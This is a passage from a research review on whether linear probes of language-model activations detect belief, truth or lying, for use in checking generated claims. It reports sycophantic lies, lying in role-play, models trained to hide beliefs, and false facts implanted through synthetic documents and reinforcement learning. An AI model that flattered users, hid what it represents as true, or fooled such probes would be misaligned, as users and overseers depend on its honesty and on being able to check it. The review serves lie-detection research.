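| Llama 2 13B | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 |

The kind of probe made little difference in the more capable models. Bao and colleagues also tried the probes on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. The AUROC on statements about animals was 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes weren't creating the distinction between true and false statements themselves.

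The trend is encouraging, but 0.5 is a very low threshold because anything better than guessing meets it. The layer also matters. Poulis and colleagues found that the reversal under negation in an 8-billion-parameter Llama disappears by the middle layers, while Levinstein and Herrmann read only the last few layers of an older model.

Bao and colleagues also trained probes on single facts and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". On Llama 3.1 8B, every probe passed on every topic. On three topics, the probes did better with "and" than with "or", which suggests that "or" is harder for this model.

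These results don't show that the model represents what "and" and "or" mean. Suppose a probe measured only how many of a sentence's two parts are true. It would still rank every true sentence above every false one in both sets, because true "and" sentences have two true parts and false ones have one or none, while true "or" sentences have one or two true parts and false ones have none. A better test would join one true statement and one false one both ways. With a single cut-off, "Lima is in Peru or Paris is in Peru" should pass and "Lima is in Peru and Paris is in Peru" should fail.

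AUROC also can't show whether the scores behave like probabilities. If a model gives one claim a probability of 0.8 and another 0.7, the probability that both are true must lie between 0.5 and 0.7, and the probability that at least one is true must be 0.8 or more. A probe's scores could break both rules and still rank every true sentence above every false one.

Coherence, like accuracy, is not enough on its own to make a truth signal count as a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes with the label-free method of Burns and colleagues. The probes gave statements and their negations almost perfectly opposite scores, but were only 50% to 57% accurate. They had learned to detect the word "not". In the last layer, they gave plain statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, whether or not the statements were true.

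That training method also pushes scores toward 0 and 1. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 for a pair are perfectly coherent, but 0.99 and 0.01 get a lower penalty. Such a probe might show which side of the pair the model represents as more likely, but it couldn't be expected to give the claim about Vovin a score of 0.48 when the model represents it as about equally likely to be true or false.

### Verdicts that shift with context

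A belief should change when relevant evidence arrives and stay the same otherwise. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this with school science questions. In one example, the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and the probe scores a sentence saying that "June" is the correct answer. The researchers put premises before this sentence, for example that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. In other versions, they denied the premises or replaced them with unrelated ones or random characters.

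The results below are for a logistic probe on Llama 2 7B, trained on questions without premises.

| What precedes the answer | Average score if the premises support it | Average score if they contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The premises, stated as correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| The premises, stated as incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Relevant premises moved the probe's scores in the right direction. But unrelated premises shifted the scores about 90% as much as relevant ones did, and random characters shifted them slightly more than relevant ones did. Training the probe on text that included premises roughly halved these errors.

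The last row of the table is also odd. Calling a supporting premise incorrect should not make the answer more likely, yet its score rises from 0.50 to 0.59. The model may be using stored information that the premise is true despite the denial, which would be sensible, or the mere mention of a related fact may raise the score. Schouten and colleagues compared two versions of another 7-billion-weight model and found that the instruction-tuned one depended more on whether the text affirmed or denied the premise. Training a model to be an assistant may therefore make it more likely to treat earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its stored information.

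All these models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. The experiment suggests a simple test for any score. Someone checking the Vovin claim could put a few unrelated sentences in front of it and see how much its score of 0.48 changes. If the score ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the model has no stable representation of the claim's truth for the probe to detect.

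### Uniformity across kinds of truth

The most thorough test of whether one direction serves for every subject comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They collected true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water at sea level
- logical, such as "99 < 100"
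- fictional, such as "Peter Pan can fly"
- ethical, where the model judges whether a described action is wrong

Four of the sets have about 1,200 statements each, written by a Gemini model and filtered by hand. The ethical set has 4,000, adapted from an existing collection. The main experiments used logistic probes on the answer's average activations at layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B.

A probe trained on any one kind of statement worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. This is stronger evidence for a shared direction than earlier tests that only changed the topic from cities to chemical elements.

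The same probes failed on two sets of lies. One set contained sycophantic lies, answers that agree with the user against the model's own view. To collect them, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with an introduction from a supposed expert who named a preferred answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. For comparison, they used the same question and expert, but had the expert prefer the model's original answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth told the two cases apart with an AUROC of about 0.55, little better than guessing.

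These answers may not have been lies. A professor's opinion is evidence, so a model that changed its answer might also have changed what it represented as true, and a truth probe would then be right not to flag the new answer. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions on which the model had been fairly confident, or only those it had answered correctly. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

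In the other set, the user tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Since the user now expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies. A probe that tracked only truth should score close to 0 on this set. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they did not consistently track either the truth or the user's expectations.

When the researchers trained one probe on all the sets together, it did well on each. They conclude that a general direction exists but that training on a single kind of statement doesn't find it. That seems right, but "truth" may be the wrong name for this direction, because it has to put a true statement on the honest side in most conversations and on the dishonest side when the user has asked for lies. "Honesty by the standards of the conversation" is a better description, and checking biographies requires something closer to plain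 truth.

#### Predicting which probes transfer

Ying and colleagues can predict almost exactly how well a probe trained on one set will do on another. They compare the probe's coefficients, **w**(A), with those of a probe trained on the other set, **w**(B):

similarity = **w**(A)ᵀ**Σw**(B) / √(**w**(A)ᵀ**Σw**(A) · **w**(B)ᵀ**Σw**(B))

**Σ** is the covariance matrix of the activations on the test statements. Without it, the formula would give the ordinary cosine of the angle between the two directions.

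Suppose a model has two independent activations, one with a variance of 100 and the other with a variance of 1. Two probes have coefficients (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 25)/26 = −0.92, which suggests they point in nearly opposite directions. Weighting by the covariance matrix **Σ** instead gives a similarity of (100 − 25)/(100 + 25) = 0.6, because the second activation hardly varies and the probes' opposite coefficients on it rarely matter.

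Across pairs of datasets, this measure accounts for 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Earlier studies that found nearly perpendicular truth directions for different tasks may therefore have overstated how different those directions are.

The measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. If one probe is nearly perfect on those statements and the other gives similar scores, the other must do well too. Computing the measure requires training a probe on labeled examples of the new kind of statement, and anyone who has those examples can use them to test the old probe directly.

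#### Chat models and their base versions

Ying and colleagues then compared chat models with their base versions, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained as assistants. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all but the ethical one) detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 8-billion and 70-billion-weight Llama models. In the chat versions, it was 0.59 and 0.62, respectively. The directions for sycophancy and for the other kinds of truth were also less similar in the chat versions.

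The researchers suggest that this may explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do. The experiment shows that the two changes occur together but doesn't establish that one causes the other. In the Qwen models, the shift in directions appeared only when the probes were trained with a much stronger penalty on large coefficients.

#### Many directions at once

To see what else the activations contain, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the sets, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process. The first five directions they found are at right angles to one another, and all work on every set. After deleting these and several that worked on only some sets, they found directions that separated true from false in a single set but performed close to chance on the others.

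The "spectrum" in the title is this mix of general, partly shared and specific directions. Because they coexist, studies that found a universal direction and studies that found separate ones could both be right, and no single direction can be called the model's representation of truth.

Sycophancy seems to be more than one thing. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tested probes on five sycophancy datasets with small Llama models. The datasets fell into two groups, and probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. Transfer improved when the activations were first reduced to three numbers measuring how much the model resembled characters such as a flatterer or a blunt advisor.

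Most claims in a biography are empirical, the kind on which probes transfer best. Uniformity becomes a serious problem when a check has to catch a new kind of lie. Joint training covers only the kinds of lie in the training data, and Ying and colleagues warn that coverage is never guaranteed.

### Whether the model uses the signal

To count as a belief, a truth signal has to affect what the model does. A signal could track the truth without having any effect, just as a thermometer on an engine can track its temperature while playing no part in how the engine runs. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model advising someone who is going out in the rain. If researchers shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false and it then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, the model was using that representation.

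Marks and Tegmark had already shown that shifting activations along their truth direction changes whether a model labels a statement true or false. That is a narrow use, since the prompt asks for exactly such a label. Ying and colleagues tried a broader one on the 8-billion-weight Llama. For about 1,000 factual questions, they compared the right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name:

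difference = ln P(right answer) − ln P(wrong answer)

They then shifted the output of layer 15 along one of the directions they had found. The specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, which made the right answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which made the right answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one.

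These effects were small and were largest on questions where the model already strongly favored the right answer. They changed its confidence without reliably changing its answers. The test may also have been unfair to the general direction, because all the questions were factual and that direction covers sycophancy as well as facts. The direction specific to sycophancy did even worse. Still, the result is a problem for the idea of a single belief representation, because the direction that best met the standard of uniformity did not improve the model's answers, and most of those that did worked on only one kind of statement. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, which a probe can detect but the model doesn't use as a unit.

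Schouten and colleagues found evidence that a model uses its truth signal in another way. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, they shifted the activations for a premise toward false and then scored the answer that followed. Answers that the premise supported became less likely, by up to about ten percentage points, and answers that it contradicted became more likely. If the model had just copied the shift from one sentence to the next, both groups would have moved in the same direction. The model seems to have used its representation of whether the premise was true to evaluate the answer, which is much of what people expect of a belief.

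For plain factual claims, the signal that a well-tested probe reads in a capable model can reasonably be called a "belief." It is accurate on settled facts, fairly coherent in the middle layers, and similar across subjects. The evidence that the model uses this signal is the weakest part of the case, because the effects are small and depend on the direction. The term is hardest to defend in conversations that give the model a reason to say something other than what it represents as true, which is where the check most depends on it.

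### A fictional fact and a role

"Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in Tolkien's novel and false as history. Probes trained on fictional statements transfer well to empirical ones, so this sentence scores much like a fact about boiling water along the shared direction. People similarly accept such sentences by silently adding "in the story". But a probe's score doesn't show which standard the model applied. If an answer presented a legend as history, the claim could pass the check because it matches the legend. The extractor can prevent this by including the standard in the claim, as in "Frodo was a real person."

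When a model plays a character, its own beliefs and the character's may differ, so a probe's designer has to choose which to detect. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* gave three models 15 characters to play, including a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. Each character answered about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its views conflict with the facts. The paper defines a model's default belief as the answer the model gives consistently, over five attempts, when acting as a helpful assistant with no reason to lie. A character's false answer therefore counts as a lie even if it fits the character. The paper justifies this choice on safety grounds, because users see the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a character.

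Most of the older probes seemed to cope, but the character's prompt always came before a false answer and the assistant's prompt before a true one, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt. These are results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | AUROC, each answer after its own prompt | AUROC, both answers after the character's prompt |
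|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| Simple facts in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The last row shows the paper's own probe. Its training data include questions the model was told to get wrong, with both the false answer it was told to give and the true answer it was told not to give, each labeled by whether it is true. On these questions the true answer disobeys the instruction, so the probe can't use obedience as a substitute for truth. It also scored 1.0 on the bracket test.

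This is good evidence that the model still represents the Moon landing as real while it plays someone who denies it. But the assistant had answered every question in the test correctly, so its default beliefs always matched the facts, and the test can't show whether the probe follows the beliefs or the facts. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the probe that relies on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three of the paper's tests for known confounds but still scored 0.171 in the role-play test.

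It is also easier to detect when a model is playing a role on request than when it is really hiding a belief. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built 13 models with hidden beliefs and used the models' written reasoning to verify those beliefs. Every detector that read activations or word probabilities did much worse on these models than on models told to lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

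### A claim the model has never met

Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest using such claims to test whether a probe's scores indicate uncertainty when no other answer is reasonable. The score should be close to 0.5 for both "even" and "odd". Scores such as 0.9 for both would reveal a fault, even though nobody knows the right answer.

Levinstein and Herrmann propose a related test for intermediate scores. The prompt describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, and the probe scores the statement that a ball drawn at random is purple. If the scores reflect degrees of belief, this one should be about 0.4. If a probe passed many tests of this kind, a score like Vovin's 0.48 would be easier to interpret.

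An ordinary probe is trained on statements labeled true or false, and nothing in that training determines its score for a claim about which the model has no information. The score could take any value, depending on incidental features of the wording.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes adding a third verdict, neither true nor false, to the usual two. Suppose a three-way probe gave one claim 0.48 for true, 0.47 for false and 0.05 for neither, and gave another claim 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The first result suggests that the model has conflicting information about the claim, and the second suggests that it has no information. A two-way probe might score both claims at about 0.5 and miss this difference.

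Their method, sAwMIL, combines two existing techniques. Multiple-instance learning labels a whole group of items, here the tokens of a statement, and identifies during training which of them carry the signal. Conformal prediction uses labeled examples to decide which labels remain possible for a new claim. If 90% of those examples scored at least 0.2 for their correct label, the method keeps every label that scores at least 0.2 on the new claim. The correct label will then be among those kept about 90% of the time, if new claims resemble the examples. This leaves both "true" and "false" possible for the first claim above, and only "neither" for the second.

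But "neither" can mean several things. "France is hexagonal" is too vague to be simply true or false. The claim about the stars is either true or false, but nobody can tell which. The claim about Vovin is false, and a model may or may not have the information to reject it. For checking an answer, the third value is useful only if it describes the model's state, so the training examples have to be claims about which the model has nothing stored. Claims about invented people are an obvious choice, but a probe trained on them might learn to recognize unfamiliar names, and it could classify "Alexander Vovin" as unfamiliar even when the model has his academy stored correctly.

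## Ignorance, mistaken belief and lying

Three models writing a biography of Alexander Vovin might each falsely state that he was a fellow of the American Academy. The first has nothing stored about his memberships and names a plausible academy. The second learned the false claim during training. The third represents the claim as false but writes it anyway. A fact-checker using documents would mark the same error in all three biographies.

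A check that reads beliefs should score the three errors differently. The guess should score near one half or get the verdict "neither". The learned error should score high, because that model represents the claim as true. Only the lie should score low, so even a perfect reading of belief would clearly flag just one of the three errors.

Most truth probes learn from labels that record whether a claim is true, so their score for a guess should reflect how often such guesses are right. If 90% of a model's guesses about academies are wrong, a calibrated probe that recognizes a guess should score it at about 0.1. That score helps someone looking for errors but misleads someone looking for lies, because a claim the model has no information about gets the same low score as one it represents as false.

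### Guesses and strong associations

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored information about a subject, whether or not the answer is true. Asked to complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model with nothing stored about her might write "Portland". Barack Obama's name, by contrast, often appears near "Chicago" in training text, which could lead a model to write that he studied in Chicago or that he was born there. The paper treats the first statement as correct, but both are false. Obama taught law in Chicago but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

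The experiments used simpler facts, namely a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Cheang and colleagues gave 12,293 prompts, such as "The name of the father of [person] is", to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and sorted the responses in two steps.

1. They compared each answer with the one in Wikidata, an online database, and had another language model judge the unclear cases. Llama was right 3,506 times.
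2. For each wrong answer, they blocked the attention that carries information from the person's name to later tokens, and measured how much this changed the model's probabilities for the next word.

The measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the list of probabilities before blocking and Q the list afterwards, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2

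The divergence is 0 if the two lists are identical and about 0.69 if they have no possible word in common. Suppose a model considers only two names, Robert and Michael. If blocking changes their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.19, so the answer depended heavily on whose father the prompt was about. If blocking changes them from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.45 and 0.55, it is 0.001, and the model would have written much the same thing about anybody.

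The researchers set the cut-off at the average divergence for correct answers. Of the wrong answers, 1,406 exceeded it and were errors driven by a strong association with the person. The other 7,381 were closer to guesses. The division is rough, since some correct answers must also fall below the cut-off, and some of the "guesses" probably rest on stored associations too.

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. The figures are AUROC scores for the Llama model.

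| Signal | Guesses | Strong-association errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention paid to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views, which come from outside the model, detect guesses almost as well as activations do, so a high score on such data is weak evidence that a probe detects truth. Comparing five sampled answers with one another showed the same pattern, scoring about 0.84 on guesses and 0.62 on strong-association errors.

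An overall average can hide the weakness. About 84% of Llama's errors were guesses. A single probe with an AUROC of 0.93 on guesses and 0.69 on the other errors would have an AUROC of about 0.89 on all errors together. That would look excellent, even though the probe does badly on about one error in six.

The activations suggest why the two kinds of error differ. When the model guesses, little information specific to the person reaches the last token, so its activations mostly reflect the wording of the prompt. At layer 25, the average cosine similarity between activations was about 0.5 for different guesses, but about 0.2 for correct answers and strong-association errors, because each of those answers carried information about a different person. A probe can therefore learn the pattern that guesses share, while strong-association errors have no similar pattern for it to learn.

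### Errors about popular subjects

The mix of errors changes with the subject's popularity. For the least-viewed people, 94% of Llama's answers were guesses, 5% were correct and 1% were strong-association errors. For the most-viewed, 52% were correct, 34% were guesses and 14% were strong-association errors. The share of errors that came from strong associations therefore rose from about 1% to 29%.

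Guesses were the more common error even for famous people. But if users mostly ask about well-known subjects, the errors that probes miss will be more frequent in practice than in a test full of obscure names. Users may also be less likely to doubt a confident answer about famous people.

Training a model to refuse had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 prompts that it had answered with guesses and to keep answering 1,000 that it had got right. It then refused 82% of new guesses but only 28% of strong-association errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of questions it could answer correctly. When they trained it to refuse strong-association errors instead, it refused only 33% of new ones.

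These results are good evidence that a probe can appear to detect falsehood when it is detecting ignorance. They are weaker evidence that activations contain no information distinguishing the other errors from correct answers. The researchers selected those errors because they depend on the subject as much as correct answers do, so any detector that relies on that dependence would fail. Their last-token probe also read only the final layer, whereas probes often work better nearer the middle. The last token in their analysis comes just before the answer, and a model that completes "Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" might still represent the finished sentence as false.

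A strong association is therefore not necessarily a belief. To study mistaken belief, researchers need errors that the model demonstrably accepts, and they can create such errors themselves.

### Implanting a false belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts in models and measured how deeply the models came to believe them. They define belief depth by three things:

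- Generality is whether the model uses the fact in related tasks. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and should take it into account when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness is whether the belief survives challenge. The researchers told models that they had been trained on something false, asked them to criticize a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against it over four turns.
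- Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the fact resemble those for things it learned normally.

The first two overlap with Herrmann and Levinstein's standards of coherence and use, but test behavior in a much wider range of situations.

The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts. Some were plausible, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025, after the model's training data ended. Others contradicted recent events in the training data or were subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane. The most extreme contradicted basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

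Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting the facts. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts for each fact, and the researchers kept the most convincing one. For direct weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weight matrices. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

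| Measure | Prompting | Direct weight editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Mostly good | Poor | Mostly good |
| Robustness | Collapses under challenge | Poor | Good, except for some extreme facts |
| Standard truth probe | Mostly reads the falsehood as true | Less successful | Mostly reads the falsehood as true |
| Stricter probe | Recognizes the falsehood | Recognizes the falsehood | Misses the most plausible falsehoods |

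Weight editing often implanted one consequence of a fact without the others, which fits the earlier evidence that edits don't spread to related facts. When challenged, the models trained on documents produced counterarguments and cited supporting details from the invented account. In a test of Qwen3 32B on six facts, prompting the model to think critically for up to about 1,200 extra tokens barely weakened the beliefs.

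Beliefs in the extreme facts were less consistent. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that contained it, so a single yes-or-no verdict on whether the model believes the law would leave out some of the evidence.

### What the probes read

The standard probes in these experiments resemble the ones used to check claims. Slocum and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the altered model's layer 35 activations from 200 true and false quiz answers. They then tested this probe on pairs of statements, one containing the implanted falsehood and the other the original fact. An implant counted as successful only if the probe classified the falsehood as true and the fact as false.

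When prompting or training on synthetic documents implanted a false fact, the probes usually classified it as true unless it was extreme. A probe used to check the altered model's answers would therefore pass the implanted errors and flag correct statements of the original facts. It would still be measuring the model's beliefs correctly, at least for the models trained on documents, because those models used the falsehood, defended it and represented it much as they represented true statements.

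The results for prompting are harder to explain, because the same probes classified a prompted falsehood as true even though the model abandoned it under pressure. The probes may therefore detect both what a model has stored and what it is currently treating as true, including claims in its prompt. The effect of premises on probe scores also suggests this.

The stricter test is whether any single direction separates the implanted falsehoods from true statements. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, and also used 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. The implanted true facts keep the probe from succeeding just by recognizing that a statement came from synthetic documents.

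This probe caught most of the falsehoods. For synthetic documents, it missed every falsehood about events after the training cut-off and three of the five about earlier events. This kind of probe could therefore no longer distinguish the most plausible falsehoods from real knowledge.

When a probe does catch an implanted falsehood, the model may not disbelieve it, because activations can differ for other reasons. When the researchers broke one stricter probe into components, they found some that responded to hypothetical scenarios and others that responded to how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have relied on that trace of the training process. A mistake learned from ordinary encyclopedias and websites would probably leave no such trace, so it might be harder to catch. The stricter probe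 also needs labeled examples of implanted falsehoods, and nobody has such labels for a normal model's mistakes.

### Training against a measure of belief

Making a new set of documents and a new model for every false claim is expensive, so Sutradhar and Roger tried to make one model that represents as true whatever claim its prompt supplies. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about many false claims, with each document preceded by its claim inside a special tag. At test time, they put a new false claim in the tag.

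Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses in which the model acts on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, it rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Part of that increase comes from the model mentioning its source less often, because the original model sometimes acted on a supplied fact but nearly always mentioned where it came from.

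Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward responses that acted on the fact and never mentioned the source, even in the model's written reasoning. On some tests, the resulting model nearly matched one trained on documents about a single fact. But the reward measured nearly the same thing as the belief rate, so the training could have taught the model not to mention the tag without changing what it represented as true. The researchers warn that a high belief rate is less trustworthy after this training.

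The Jacobian lens, which shows words that activations tend to make the model say, served as a separate check. Words such as "false" appeared no more for tagged falsehoods than for true facts, both before and after the reinforcement learning. This supports the interpretation that the model believed the falsehoods, since the training didn't reward a low lens score. However, when a user twice disputed the falsehood, the model gave it up more often than models trained on that falsehood alone. The belief was therefore relatively shallow, even though the lens had found no sign of disbelief, much as the standard probes had found none in the prompted models.

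### Right answers that a model doesn't write

Some models write a false answer even though their activations favor the true one. This can happen even when a model has no apparent reason to mislead anyone, so it may not be lying, although it could look like it.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to detect wrong answers and found that they worked best when reading the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut's capital. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.85 at the answer and 0.71 at the end of the response. They then sampled 30 responses to each question and used the probe to choose among them. This hardly helped on questions the model usually answered correctly, but when it mostly gave wrong answers, accuracy rose in some cases by 30 to 40 percentage points over the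 model's usual choice.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this observation into a definition of hidden knowledge. For each question, they collect right and wrong answers and form every pair of one right and one wrong answer. The model's knowledge, K, is the fraction of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score:

K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs)

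The score can be external, using only the probabilities the model outputs, or internal, using its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher K than every external one.

Their example is a question about which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. With Gemma 2 9B, there were two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

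| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, but a check that flagged every claim below 0.5 would flag all six answers. Hidden knowledge in this sense means that the activations can rank competing answers to one question. A claim from a biography usually comes without alternatives, so its score has to be meaningful on its own. To make better use of this kind of knowledge, the extractor could write a few alternatives to a low-scoring claim, such as other academies for Vovin, for the probe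 to compare.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. A 40% gap would mean, for example, that the probe ranked 70% of pairs correctly when the external score ranked 50% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

They also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9% of the questions, none of the sampled answers was right, but the probe ranked the right answer first once the researchers added it. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, because many right answers were missing from the samples. Adding those answers raised accuracy to 32.0%.

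### How hidden the knowledge is

Later work has made hidden knowledge look less mysterious. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" every time, which was correct for exactly half of them, but a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

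As with the activation oracle that kept replying "No", most of that information was already in the model's output scores. The margin is the score for "YES" minus the score for "NO", and the model answers "YES" when the margin is above zero. If two valid conclusions had margins of 3.4 and 3.1 and two invalid ones had margins of 2.8 and 2.5, the model would answer "YES" to all four, even though the valid ones had higher margins.

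The model would answer "YES" to all four, even though the margins rank them perfectly. In the experiment, the margins alone reached an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and giving the model four worked examples had almost the same effect.

In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to 0.008. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions and found that ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted errors as well as or better than probes. The smaller models often failed by writing fragments, and those mistakes were recognizable without the activations.

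This undermines claims of hidden knowledge that rest on comparing a probe with the model's final answer. It doesn't fully explain Gekhman and colleagues' result. They had already compared the probe with output probabilities, and K depends only on the order of the scores, so shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change it. Villuri and colleagues also used logic and maze puzzles, where a model works out a verdict instead of recalling a fact. A reasonable conclusion is that any test of a truth probe should compare it with the model's own "true" and "false" scores, and that the remaining hidden knowledge is smaller than early studies suggested and varies between models.

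Another explanation is that recall depends on context. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply the missing name or date after reading the text that originally came before it, and as known if the model can answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For instance, the model should be able to say where Oasis played its first show and which famous band first played at that club.

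GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but, without written reasoning, failed to know roughly a quarter to a third of them. The definitions account for some of this gap, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeds on all four questions. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on each task or question would encode 99% of facts and know 66%. But the definitions can't explain why failures were concentrated on rare subjects. Gemini 3 Pro knew 84.6% of the encoded facts from popular pages and 63.3% of those from obscure pages.

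By reasoning before answering, reasoning models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts that they encoded but didn't otherwise recall. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes such gains to the extra computation and to related facts that the model recalls as it reasons, though facts invented during reasoning make the final answer less accurate. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may often bring out knowledge that seemed visible only in activations.

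They also found that models could recognize answers in multiple-choice questions that they failed to produce unaided. This helps when checking finished claims, because a model that couldn't recall Vovin's academy while writing may still detect a mismatch when it processes the claim afterwards. A low score would then help find the error, but it would be poor evidence that the model represented the claim as false when it wrote it.

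### Telling the cases apart

A model with hidden knowledge can contradict what it believes without lying, because a lie also requires an intent to mislead. Gemma's tendency to write "BMW" gives no sign of such an intent, and a score for the claim can't show whether the model had one.

Probes detect many lies that models tell on instruction. Cooney and colleagues tested activation probes and other detectors on such lies across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion weights, and found that the detectors worked better on more capable models. The models they trained to hide beliefs were much harder to catch, and many probes also missed sycophantic answers. Cooney and colleagues add that in earlier work, researchers often hadn't verified that models trained to lie believed the opposite of what they said, so a probe that missed those "lies" may have read the belief correctly.

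*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies Chinese models that make false statements on sensitive topics because of censorship, not because researchers designed them to. Three highly capable models scored below 30% for honesty, and two elicitation techniques raised their scores notably. The models therefore had at least some of the correct information when they gave false answers.

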